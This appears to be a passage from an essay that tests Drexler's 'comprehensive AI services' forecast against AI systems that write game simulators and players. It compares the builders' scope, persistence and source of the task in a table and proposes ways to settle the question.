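Drexler's supporters can argue that code world models are almost exactly what he forecast. A client supplies a game, an automated process builds a player for it, and the player can do nothing else. The process is a service with a budget and an end point. AlphaEvolve likewise improves an algorithm against a score that people chose, then stops. In *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026), writing from inside Google, suggest that general AI may arrive in a distributed form, as societies of agents whose joint abilities exceed those of any one model.

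Drexler's critics can point out that the builder is a general language model, the same kind of system that writes essays and plays Werewolf, whereas Drexler had pictured many specialised systems doing the development. Fairly little software surrounds the model, and a more capable one could decide for itself to write a simulator, test it, train a network and enter the result in a tournament. To its user, such a model would be one system that plays any game, and the narrow players would be tools it makes along the way, much as a person writes out a multiplication.

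More examples of AI writing game code won't settle the matter, because each side can describe the same run in a way that fits its view. Examining three properties of the builder would settle it.

| Property | Favours CAIS | Favours its critics | Code world models and AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | It does one stage, or builds only one kind of product | It plans the whole project and does unrelated work equally well | A general model doing a fixed set of jobs |
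| Persistence | It stops when it delivers the player | It carries memory and plans from one project to the next | The process stops at a target or budget |
| Source of the task | A person names the game and defines success | It chooses which games or methods are worth pursuing | People chose both |

The existing builders are clearly services when judged by persistence and the source of the task. The case is mixed on scope, because the language model could do far more than its role in these experiments required, but people kept that role small by writing the steps around it.

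Persistence may prove the most important of the three, because developers will have a reason to provide it if it is profitable. A builder that remembered why its last simulator failed, and which network worked for games with hidden information, might finish the next game in half the time. Hanson's rule about firms would then favour keeping the work in one system, since each project would depend on the last. But if a new builder could do as well with a written record of those lessons, separate services would work just as well. Researchers could test this by giving both kinds of builder the same series of unfamiliar games and the same budget, and counting how many decisions people had to make for each.

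Who sets the task is a separate question from how much of the work an AI can do, since a highly capable agent could still act only on instructions. A laboratory might ask one agent only for "the strongest possible Stratego player" and leave everything else to it. That agent would do nearly all the work of the Ataraxos team, so the critics would be right about its scope. Drexler would still be right that people choose what AI is for.

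### Who does the remaining work

For small board and card games with clear written rules, AI can now write the simulator, the encoding of moves and a function that roughly estimates who is winning. People choose the game, provide examples of correct play and decide whether the result is good enough. Drexler predicted this change in human roles.

It is less clear whether AI can do this work for large games. No project described here had AI build a superhuman player of an unfamiliar game from start to finish. Faster coding would also do little to speed up some of the work on a game like Dota 2, such as connecting to software that another company keeps changing and waiting for long training runs. AI could probably take over much of the rest, including the search for training settings that OpenAI's team did by hand, but there is least evidence that it can invent new methods.

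This kind of automation reduces the human effort each game takes, but it doesn't make the engineering general. A code world model that an AI writes for one card game is as specific to that game as anything OpenAI wrote for Dota 2. Low human effort on a new game used to support the general-methods reading, but anyone using it as evidence now also has to check how much game-specific code the AI wrote.
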